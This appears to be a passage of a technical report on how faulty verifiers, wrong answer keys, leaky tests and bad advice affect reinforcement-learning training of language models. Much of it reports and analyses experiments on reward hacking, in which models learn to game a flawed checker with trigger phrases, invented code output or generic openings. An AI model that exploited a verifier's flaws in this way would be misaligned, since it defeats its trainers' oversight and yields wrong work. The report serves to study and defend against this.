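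A verifier's two error rates usually differ, which further complicates learning. The clinic's senior physician accepts 90% of right suggestions and 30% of wrong ones. If a diagnosis has probability r of being right given the notes, she will accept it with probability 0.3 + 0.6r. A learner that predicts her most likely mark will accept the diagnosis whenever this probability exceeds 50%, which means whenever r exceeds one third. Even with unlimited examples, it would approve some diagnoses that are nearly twice as likely to be wrong as right. If she accepted 60% of wrong suggestions, the learner would approve everything, although her J would still be 0.3.

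Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), correct for this by changing the loss. For a given prediction, let L(right) be the loss if the suggestion is in fact right and L(wrong) the loss if it is in fact wrong. With a false acceptance rate F and a false rejection rate R, the corrected loss is

- ((1 − F) × L(right) − R × L(wrong)) / J if the verifier accepted the suggestion
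- ((1 − R) × L(wrong) − F × L(right)) / J if the verifier rejected it

For the physician, F is 0.3, R is 0.1 and J is 0.6. Suppose the learner predicts that a suggestion is right, and its loss is 0 if the prediction is correct and 1 if not. The corrected loss is −0.17 if she accepts the suggestion and 1.5 if she rejects it. If the suggestion is right, the corrected loss averages 0.9 × (−0.17) + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0. If it is wrong, the average is 0.3 × (−0.17) + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1. These averages equal the losses that perfect labels would give.

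The correction removes the bias, but the learner still needs more examples because dividing by J magnifies chance variation. The main term in Natarajan and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to 1/J. The formula also requires both error rates, which their theory assumes the learner knows. In their experiments, they chose the rates by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping those that best predicted held-out data. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need for these rates the bottleneck in applying most such methods, which require clean labels, several labels per item or extra assumptions to estimate them. It proposes a loss meant to work without the rates.

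### Learning from wrong rewards

A learner in RL compares the rewards of its own answers instead of learning to reproduce labels. A verifier that accepts both right and wrong answers too often therefore misleads it less, since this raises the reward for both. Rad and colleagues work out the consequences for the simplest case, in which a language model answers a question correctly with probability p and incorrectly otherwise.

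The first step is the average reward. The verifier rewards a share T of right answers and a share F of wrong ones, so the share of all answers that earn a reward is

q = F + Jp

Rewards are usually normalized by subtracting their mean, q, and dividing by their standard deviation, σ, which is √(q(1 − q)) for pass-or-fail rewards. Right answers then average (T − q)/σ and wrong ones (F − q)/σ, a gap of J/σ. If p is 50% and the verifier has the physician's error rates, right answers average +0.61 and wrong ones −0.61, compared with +1 and −1 for a perfect verifier.

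Finally, the algorithm makes answers with high scores more likely. The expected push towards right answers is proportional to the gap J/σ and to p(1 − p), because a model that always succeeds or always fails has nothing to compare. Converting this push into a change in p brings in p(1 − p) a second time:

rate of change of p = step size × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. When J is above 0, p rises towards 100%. When J is 0, p only drifts by chance. When J is below 0, p falls towards 0, so more training makes the model worse. For example, a test suite that passed 40% of correct programs and 50% of incorrect ones would train a coding model to write incorrect programs.

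In this model, a positive J affects how fast training proceeds but not where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with perfect rewards. This estimate is approximate because σ also depends on the verifier's errors. Gupta and Joshi note that the signal scales exactly with J only in algorithms that subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

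The effect of σ can be large. Two verifiers both have a J of 0.3 if one accepts 30% of right answers and no wrong ones, while the other accepts every right answer and 70% of wrong ones. On a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, J/σ is 1.76 for the first verifier and 0.68 for the second, so the model learns 2.6 times as fast with the first. On a question it gets right 90% of the time, the two values are reversed. False acceptances therefore slow learning more at the start, when most answers are wrong, and false rejections slow it more near the end.

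These figures assume that the algorithm compares a very large number of answers at once. With groups of eight, the advantage shrinks to about 1.3 times, because on the hard question 78% of the first verifier's groups would contain no reward, and the model would learn nothing from them. In the coding experiment by Rad and colleagues, which began with a model that failed most problems, the verifier with only false rejections gave slightly better results. The early-training calculation explains this better than the late-training formulas they connect it with, which predict an advantage for the other verifier.

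The result that J only affects speed also depends on several assumptions:

- The verifier makes only random errors.
- Each training step is small.
- The model gets the question right at least occasionally, since training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears.
- The algorithm has no penalty for moving away from the original model.

Many developers do use such a penalty, called a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler measure of distance between probability distributions. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the pull of the rewards balances the pull of the original model, and that this point depends on J. Suppose the model starts at 50% accuracy and the penalty is weak enough for a perfect verifier to raise accuracy to 93%. By their equation, a verifier with the physician's error rates would raise it to only 86%. A limit on training time has a similar effect, because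 a model that learns more slowly has improved less when training stops.

Dropping the first assumption does more damage, as with the reviewer who passes any file that quotes a clinical guideline. Suppose the AI gives the right diagnosis in 60% of files, an ordinary wrong one in 39%, and a wrong one with a guideline quotation in the remaining 1%. The reviewer otherwise accepts 90% of right diagnoses and 10% of wrong ones. Her false acceptance rate is about 12%, and her J looks excellent at 0.78. But she always accepts wrong diagnoses with quotations, so they earn more reward on average than right ones. If the equations of Rad and colleagues are extended to these three outcomes, the quotations first lose ground to the much more common right answers, then slowly displace them. Her false acceptance rate climbs towards 100% and her J ends at −0.1, though a short training run might stop before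 this happened. The long-run outcome depends on the reward for the most highly rewarded wrong answer, which an average over wrong answers, such as J, can hide.

### Why rewards alone may not reveal the corruption

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that it can be impossible for a learner to detect such errors and discount the affected rewards. Their learner moves among situations, called states, and each state has a true reward between 0 and 1. In some states, a faulty sensor or a software bug alters the reward before the learner receives it. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

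The proof pairs any world with a second one in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the learner observes exactly the same rewards. No amount of experience lets the learner tell the two worlds apart, so it must behave the same way in both. If it earns a true reward of 0.9 per step in one, it earns 0.1 in the other.

Everitt and colleagues state the theorem in terms of *regret*, how much less true reward a learner gets than one that knows which world it is in. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner. They find this unsurprising because unlimited corruption breaks any connection between the observed and true rewards.

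Their next result is less expected because it holds even when only a few states are corrupt, most states have a fair reward, and the learner can go wherever it likes. They construct a set of worlds in which two sensible learners do almost as badly as possible in the worst case. With ten states outside the safe zone and at most two of them corrupt, the long-run regret is 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1. One learner simply maximises the observed reward. The other allows for corrupt rewards and uses Bayesian inference to estimate the true ones, but it also fails because the state that looks best on the evidence may be corrupt. These worlds are worst cases, and the theorem does not estimate how often a real verifier would resemble them.

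The remedy is to learn about a state from outside it. The robot normally learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where its sensor fails. It could also learn about the shower elsewhere, for instance from a person's careful assessment. Everitt and colleagues prove that the learner can then recover every true reward if, for each state, it has either an observation from a place known to be safe or observations from more than 2q places, of which at most q are corrupt. The second condition works because correct observations always outnumber corrupt ones.

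At the clinic, a trusted audit would meet the first condition, and three reviewers would meet the second if at most one were unreliable. But the proof assumes that corruption depends on an observation's source, not its subject, so it does not cover mistakes that all three reviewers share. Everitt and colleagues also study a learner that chooses at random among high-reward states instead of always seeking the highest reward. This can limit the damage when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

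### Bad advice when the rewards are sound

A learner with a sound verifier is in a much better position, because it can find out that its advisor is bad. Learning theorists again measure the cost as regret, here the number of extra mistakes the learner makes compared with the best single advisor in hindsight. In one standard method, all advisors start with equal weight. For each decision, the learner follows an advisor drawn at random in proportion to the weights. It then multiplies the weight of every advisor who was wrong by a fixed factor below 1. If the learner chooses this factor well, the expected number of extra mistakes over n decisions with K advisors is at most

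√(n × ln K / 2)

With ten advisors, this comes to 34 extra mistakes in 1,000 decisions (3.4%) and 107 in 10,000 (1.1%). Adding 90 useless advisors raises the figure for 1,000 decisions only to 48. The guarantee holds whatever pattern the advisors' errors follow, even if some advisors mislead the learner on purpose. The learner can also enter its own judgement as one of the advisors, so in the long run it does nearly as well as it would have done by ignoring everyone else. But it must find out after each decision which advisors were right. If it learns only whether the advice it followed was right, the number of extra mistakes grows much faster as advisors are added.

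Advice can also take the form of a bonus added to the reward. Suppose a person gives a robot 5 points each time it enters a room that looks promising. The robot may then go in and out for ever. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar failure in a boat-racing game, where a program kept circling a small lagoon to hit the same targets and lost every race. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this with *potential-based shaping*. The advisor gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a guess at how promising it is, and a move from s to s′ earns

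bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount the learner applies to rewards one step later. Without discounting, entering a room with a potential of 5 from a corridor with a potential of 0 earns 5 points, and leaving it again costs 5. Along any route, all the potentials cancel except the first and the last. If the last is 0, every route from the same starting point earns the same total bonus. The best behaviour under the true rewards therefore remains the best, even if every potential is wrong. Wrong potentials can still waste time, since the robot will search the wrong rooms first.

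A third approach, *policy shaping*, combines the learner's own preferences with the advisor's. Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2018), in *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, use a formula that Griffith and colleagues proposed in 2013:

chance of taking an action = (learner's probability × advisor's probability) / (sum of the same product over all actions)

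With two actions, this multiplies the learner's odds by the advisor's, much as the gate formula multiplies odds. The influence of the advice therefore disappears as the learner becomes certain. If the learner gives the right action a 60% chance and the advisor gives it 20%, the learner will take it only 27% of the time. Once sound rewards have raised the learner's own figure to 99%, it will take the right action 96% of the time despite the same advice.

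This protection fails if the learner can never become certain. Many learning algorithms reserve a small share of choices for random exploration. Plisnier and colleagues consider a learner that reserves only 0.1% and an advisor that favours the wrong action by 99 to 1. Under their formula, the learner chooses the wrong action about 9% of the time, however long it trains. With 5% reserved, the figure is 84%. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, can converge completely on the right action and so ignore the advice. If the learner can't converge completely, the advisor's influence has to fade over time.

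When bad advice is binding, learning cannot undo all of the harm. In another example from Plisnier and colleagues, a learner can take 1 point immediately or move to a second state, where one action earns 10 points and the other loses 10. The best plan is to move on and take the good action. But if an advisor forces the bad action in the second state, the best available result is the 1 point at the start. A policy-gradient learner learns to stay away from the second state. Q-learning, a common alternative, values each state as if the learner will be free to take the best action there, so it overestimates the second state and keeps losing 10 points. Accurate rewards help the policy-gradient learner avoid that loss, but it still earns 9 points less than it could without the forced action.

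Advice can also prevent the learner from gathering evidence that the advice is wrong. If the learner has no preference of its own and the advisor favours the wrong action by 99 to 1, the learner will try the right action about once in 100 decisions. If the advisor rules out the right action, the learner never tries it and never receives a reward that would reveal the error. A clinician who always follows the AI sees how its treatments turn out, but not how the alternatives would have done. A laboratory result solves this problem if it reveals the true diagnosis whatever the clinician chose.

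The opposite case is a learner with a good advisor and no verifier. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a language model. One model copies n correct solutions from an expert, and the other writes n solutions of its own and receives marks for them. Each solution may use up to H tokens (word fragments) and earns more reward the sooner it reaches the right answer. In the worst case, the copying model falls short of its target by an amount proportional to H/√n, while a simple method that uses the marks falls short by an amount proportional to H/n. If H and n are both 10,000, these shortfalls are 100 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The expert's solutions are all correct but differ in length, and the copying model has no marks to show it which are better.

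The theorem requires the original model's solutions to vary widely in reward and a reasonable share of them to score above the model's average. Setlur and colleagues found that the models they examined met both conditions. However, the marks in this comparison are accurate, so the result shows the value of a sound verifier but not how a poor one compares with good advice.

### Judging an advisor through a faulty verifier

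Najar and Chetouani describe an early framework for advice-taking programs in which the last of five steps is to judge the value of the advice. That step depends on the verifier, and the calculations below, which are original to this report, show how the verifier's errors distort it.

Suppose a source of answers, such as an AI or the learner's own judgement, is right with probability p. The verifier accepts a share T of its right answers and a share F of its wrong ones, so the source appears to be right at the rate

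pT + (1 − p)F = F + Jp

This is the same expression as the average reward in the model of Rad and colleagues. When the learner compares two sources, the constant F cancels, and the apparent difference between them is J times the true difference. If an advisor is right 80% of the time and the learner is right 60% of the time, the true difference is 20 percentage points, but with J = 0.4 it appears to be 8. To tell the two apart as reliably as with error-free feedback, the learner needs about 1/J² times as many trials, which is 6.25 times as many in this example. For random label errors at rate η, J equals 1 − 2η, so 1/J² is also the multiplier that follows from Angluin and Laird's analysis.

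With a perfect verifier, about 27 trials of each source give a 95% chance that the better one comes out ahead. With a verifier that accepts 40% of right answers and no wrong ones, the same chance takes about 169 trials of each. Other combinations of acceptance rates with J = 0.4 need between 3.3 and 7.8 times as many trials as a perfect verifier. The multiple varies because chance variation depends on how often the verifier accepts answers overall.

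The regret guarantee weakens in the same way. When a learner uses a faulty verifier to weigh its advisors, the original bound applies only to its apparent extra mistakes, and the limit on true extra mistakes is that bound divided by J. At J = 0.4, the limit rises from 34 extra mistakes in 1,000 decisions to 85. The learner would need 6,250 decisions to bring the limit back down to a rate of 3.4%, so the verifier's errors delay the discovery of a bad advisor but do not prevent it.

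All this assumes that the verifier treats every source alike. Suppose instead that it accepts every right answer, but also accepts 50% of the advisor's wrong answers and only 10% of the learner's. An advisor who is right 50% of the time then appears to be right 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the time. The learner, who is right 60% of the time, appears to be right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64% of the time. A learner who trusts these figures will follow the advisor, so true accuracy will fall from 60% to 50% while measured accuracy rises from 64% to 75%. More trials will only strengthen the mistaken preference. Any advisor who is right more than 28% of the time would appear more accurate than the learner.

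J is positive for both sources here, 0.5 for the advisor and 0.9 for the learner, so checking its sign would not reveal the problem. Such differences between sources are plausible when the advisor is an AI that writes convincingly. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker generators but only 17% from stronger ones.

A learner who knows the verifier's error rates for each source can undo the reversal by subtracting F from the apparent accuracy and dividing by J. This gives (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 50% for the advisor and (0.64 − 0.1)/0.9 = 60% for the learner. To estimate those rates, the learner has to check some answers without using the verifier. If it audits 40 of the advisor's answers and 50 of its own, it should find about 20 wrong answers from each source. The verifier will have accepted about ten of the advisor's wrong answers and two of the learner's.

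## Training experiments in which the verifier errs

Experimenters test how closely real training follows these equations by deliberately adding errors to a verifier. They choose a task that a program can mark correctly, such as sums with known answers, and change some of the program's marks by a known rule. They train one copy of a language model only on the resulting marks and another only on the correct ones, then score both on new questions using correct marks. Since nothing else differs, a consistent gap in their scores must come from the verifier's errors.

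### Random errors

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 57,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem. The experimenters reversed the marks on all four with a set probability, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right ones 0. With correct marks, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of problems reversed, it peaked at 72.02%. At 50%, where the marks carry no information, training failed.

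Most of the model's rise in accuracy from 5% did not require correct marks, so its result with 40% of the marks reversed, a J of only 0.2, shows less tolerance than it seems to. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using phrases such as "we know that" and "first I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the model kept reasoning until it had no room left to answer. Correct marks added 5.6 points to that peak, and reversing 40% of them removed 3.8 of those points.

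Other models tolerated fewer reversed marks. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0% when the marks were reversed on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning, but they compared only three models, and the smallest, Qwen-2.5-3B, tolerated 40%.

It also matters whether the errors hit whole groups of answers or single ones. Lv and colleagues expected reversals of single answers to do little lasting harm. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues found the opposite. Their models lost less than 2 points when up to 15% of whole groups were reversed, but 3.0 to 4.7 points when 10% of single answers were. The reason may be that some training algorithms compare answers within a group. If all eight answers to a question are right and the verifier reverses every mark, the marks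 are still equal and the model learns nothing from them. If it reverses just one, that right answer scores −2.6 relative to the group, and training makes it less likely.

Rad and colleagues varied the two error rates separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and tested it on 594 others, with five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

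| Verifier's random errors | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong programs, rejects 10% of right ones | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| Rejects 70% of right programs | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| Accepts 70% of wrong programs | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong programs, rejects 50% of right ones | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| Accepts 60% of wrong programs, rejects 50% of right ones | −0.1 | 0.16% |

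The results change direction at a J of 0, as the theory predicts. A J of −0.1 should move the model about a tenth as fast as perfect marks would, but the collapse in the last row is much faster than that. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero, and that these extra false rejections lowered J further. The runs lasted two passes through the problems, which was too short to show whether the models with noisy marks would eventually have caught up.

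At a J of 0.3, false acceptances lowered the score by 1.4 points more than false rejections did, a difference of about eight of the 594 problems. Rad and colleagues advise developers to treat false acceptances as especially dangerous. But when errors are random, which type does more harm depends on the model and the task, as the arithmetic experiments below show.

Random errors can substantially reduce a model's performance when the training budget is fixed. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, the two conditions under which the theory also predicts lower final accuracy. The runs also omitted clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

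### Systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of random and systematic errors. Their task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 new sums per step. Afterwards each model answered 500 further sums 16 times. This table gives the average share of right answers under a selection of their verifiers:

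| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
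| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the verifier's errors were random, OLMo did worse with false rejections and Qwen did slightly worse with false acceptances, although J was 0.5 in all four runs. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that false rejections slow learning most once a model is nearly always right. OLMo came closer to that level of accuracy than Qwen did.

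Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected right answers that contained the formula marker, the models stopped using the marker and then learned to add. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly every right answer. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector fail. Both then improved at arithmetic. But a model can't avoid every such error, because if a verifier rejects all answers on one subject, the model can't learn that subject.

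Two kinds of systematic false acceptance led to a plateau. Under the rule that accepted near misses, almost every answer passed by about step 50, so the marks no longer separated good answers from bad ones and learning stalled. Under the "Certainly" rule, the models learned to open with that word. Their arithmetic was mostly sound, but they had no incentive to improve it because every answer already passed.

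The "python" rule caused collapse. The models wrote out a Python program for the sum rather than just adding the word to their usual working. They had no means of running the program and invented its output. One model gave −33.0534 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637. The verifier passed such answers every time, and the models lost the ability to do the task.

These patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and, in shorter runs, a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. Some did not hold for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, so the harm from a verifier's flaw can depend on the model. Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so it never found the error and learned almost as well as with correct marks. But it collapsed under most versions of the near-miss rule, probably because it could already produce near misses and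 training gave no extra reward for doing better.

### What makes a false acceptance destructive

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python" with a measure they call *conditional advantage*. It tells how good the answers that contain a trigger are, compared with other answers to the same question. They mark every answer correctly, standardise the marks within each question's group, and average the results over the answers that contain the trigger:

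conditional advantage = average standardised true reward of the answers containing the trigger

Suppose a model writes four answers to a sum and only one is right. The right answer has a standardised reward of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A phrase that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while a phrase that appears only in wrong answers has one of −0.58. Rewarding a phrase whose conditional advantage is positive sometimes rewards good work too, but rewarding a phrase whose conditional advantage is negative mostly rewards bad work.

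To test the idea, they took 51 three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its answers. For each phrase, they trained a separate copy of the model with a verifier that accepted any answer containing it. Two things largely determined the outcome, the phrase's conditional advantage and how often the untrained model used it. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase that always passes | Conditional advantage | Share of answers at the start | True reward at the end |
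|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases that went with good answers spread along with them, and training reached a plateau whether the phrase was common or rare at first. Of the phrases that went with bad answers, the rarer one died out and did almost no harm, but the common one became dominant, and the model ended up repeating its instructions ("Please reason step by step...") instead of answering.

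The analysis by Rad and colleagues suggests why the starting frequency matters so much. They show that, among kinds of answer that earn equal reward, training favours whichever is most common at the start. A verifier that accepts every right answer and every answer with the trigger phrase rewards both equally, so the model can settle on either. If the trigger works only some of the time, right answers earn more, so training should favour them. Egashira and colleagues found roughly this when they made the "python" trigger less reliable. Learning was much slower but did not fully collapse when the trigger worked 80% of the time, and the models stopped exploiting it when it worked 50% of the time.

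A verifier with a low initial error rate can still ruin a model. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in about 13% of OLMo's answers, so a verifier that accepted every answer containing it began with a false acceptance rate of roughly 13% and a J of about 0.87. After training with this verifier, OLMo gave almost no right answers. OLMo still reached 87.4% when trained with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, which began with a J of only 0.5.

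A stricter verifier can do more damage than a more lenient one. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer to accept them on only one side. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. This is probably because accepting errors on only one side teaches the model to guess consistently too high or too low, whereas errors on both sides roughly balance around the right answer.

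Egashira and colleagues wrote these errors into the verifier by hand and tested them on one simple task. The experiments show what can happen, and why, but not how often verifiers in actual use make errors of this form.

### Errors in real answer keys and tests

One common fault in a verifier is a wrong answer key. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied keys made up of a model's own mistakes. They began with a published set of supposedly wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but 16.4% were actually right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some right answers were in a form that the original checker did not recognise. Removing these left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. Training the same model on them gave accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets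 of competition problems. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

A key of this kind rejects every right answer and accepts the wrong answers that match it, so J is below 0 on every question the model trains on. The theory predicts that accuracy on those questions will fall. On new questions, first-attempt accuracy still rose slightly after training. But it was no better than when Zhu and Kang rewarded any answer in the requested format, so the model may have learned little more than how to format its answers. Given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. Because the keys matched mistakes it already tended to make, it earned 149% more rewards on average than with correct keys and had little reason to try other approaches. Keys made of random numbers did more damage, leaving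 the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started.

Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used set of exercises in turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than on the originals. This is stronger evidence of practical harm than the mathematics runs, because nobody planted the errors and the models were much larger.

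In programming, the verifier's usual fault is that its tests miss bugs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 tasks from MBPP. Half of the runs set the reward with the original tests, about three per task, and the other half with extra tests, about 105 per task. Zhang fixed the main analysis before seeing the results and scored every model on 292 other tasks with the extra tests.

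The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but this made almost no difference on new tasks. Models trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The gap was also below Zhang's limit of 1.5 points for models from two other families. On the tasks with the leakiest tests, nearly half of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 such programs from the first model and judged 48% to be wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests.

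The weak tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, so the tests' errors were systematic, but the models did not learn to exploit them. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training. On the task with the most lasting errors, the 55 wrong programs were all different, so no single trick had spread. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang concludes that the tests failed to catch errors the models already made and did not cause new ones.

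The result is only partly reassuring, because training with either set of tests raised accuracy on the new tasks by less than 3 points, which left little improvement for the weak tests to reduce. The loss could be larger for a model that learns more from training or trains for longer.

### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Plesner and colleagues called their paper *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, while Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed both, argue that the two papers are about different kinds of error. Random reversals favour no particular wrong answer and largely cancel out over many questions. An answer key that contains the model's own mistake rewards that mistake whenever the model repeats it.

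The measured losses also differ less than the papers' titles do. Zhu and Kang's model lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 with half of the keys wrong. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points with 40% of questions reversed, and they described it as highly robust. They compared the loss with a 70-point gain over the untrained model, while Zhu and Kang compared theirs with what correct keys would have achieved.

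Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the kind of harm an error does depends on its structure, and the amount on its rate. They cite several cases in which models found exploitable errors that nobody had planted. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against an AI judge that tended to accept generic opening words, and 94% of the model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In experiments by Li and colleagues with another AI judge, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Plesner and colleagues found that the best reward was 0.704 with a verifier of 4 billion parameters, compared with 0.871 with one of 30 billion.

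Ordinary false rejections did less damage in these studies. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting a rule-based checker's mistaken rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers only roughly predicted its value in training. In another study, AI judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

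### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (2026), by Shao and colleagues, reports gains from rewards assigned at random, regardless of the answer. J is 0 for such rewards, so the theory predicts only aimless drift. Yet according to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

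Shao and colleagues think that training amplified a behaviour the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it cannot run, and training with uninformative rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. The researchers attribute the increase to clipping, which they say favours behaviour that is already common. Writing code without running it ruined the models in the "python" experiment, so whether this behaviour helps depends on the model and the task.

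Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues object that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the effect. They also report gains in models outside the Qwen family, which they attribute to the models' existing strength. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

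Zhu and Kang found that some of the supposedly wrong answers were right. This is relevant to the experiment in *Spurious Rewards* in which the model trained on wrong answer keys, but it does not explain the gains from random rewards, which use no answer key.

This dispute affects how far the other results can be trusted. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics. If a Qwen model can gain 21 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, a high score on that test is weak evidence that it has learned from a faulty verifier. Egashira and colleagues generated new sums for training and testing, so their results are less open to this problem. Few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central findings rest on a single run. The survey found no training experiments with faulty verifiers for AI agents that carry out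 long tasks.

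## Training experiments in which the advisor errs

To study a bad advisor, experimenters keep the rewards correct and worsen only the advice. Most have done this in small games, where a program can give advice of any chosen quality and the game supplies a correct reward.

### One faulty stage in eight

Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, write an advice policy, a program that recommends an action for each situation. In their main task, a simulated robot on a grid must find a key, pick it up, go to a locked door, open it, go to a free square, drop the key, find a box and pick up the box. It earns a reward only if it completes all eight stages. The original advice was optimal at every stage. Kadkol and Wong then replaced the advice for one or two stages with random actions and trained five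 learners on each version.

Before training, the learner used 200 games played by a copy of the advice policy to estimate how much reward usually followed each situation. It gave every action in a situation the same estimate, so the estimates showed which situations were promising but not which actions were better. During training, it followed the advice on 25% of its moves at first and on 2.5% after the first fifth of the run. On its other moves, it acted at random or on its own estimates.

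| Stage with random advice | Return from following the advice alone | Learner's return |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door, or picking up the key | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within 500,000 moves |
| Going to the door | about 0.56 | similar, after a short delay |
| Finding the box | about 0.2 | similar, but only near the end of training |

The slowest advised learners received random advice both for going to the door and for finding the box. Their return levelled off at about 0.6, with large differences between runs. The return of a learner without advice stayed near zero throughout.

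Each version in the table had one faulty stage out of eight, so the number of faults does not explain the differences. A robot that acts at random in front of a key or a door soon does the right thing by chance, but one that wanders at random may take a very long time to reach a box across the room. Even the advice that scored 0.2 was valuable, because it got the robot through the door and left the learner only one stage to work out.

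The reward stayed correct in all these runs, and the recovery depended on it, because the robot had no other way to learn that walking straight to the box was better than the wandering its advisor recommended. But a correct reward was not enough without advice, since an unaided robot almost never finished the task and so had almost nothing to learn from.

### Copying the advisor's actions

Kadkol and Wong also trained the learner more directly, on the advised actions from successful games. These learners started well because they reproduced the advice, but their returns fell to near zero between 500,000 and 1 million moves. By 2 million moves, learners with one faulty stage had recovered to only 0.4 to 0.7. With random advice for picking up the key and finding the box, returns were still only about 0.2. Kadkol and Wong think that new experience overwrote the copied behaviour before the learner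 had found a replacement for the faulty stage.

The copied mistakes may not be the only cause. The two methods also differed in whether they kept failed games and how they worked out the value of each situation. In an easy task, where the robot only had to reach a goal square, the performance of learners that copied undamaged advice also dipped at first.

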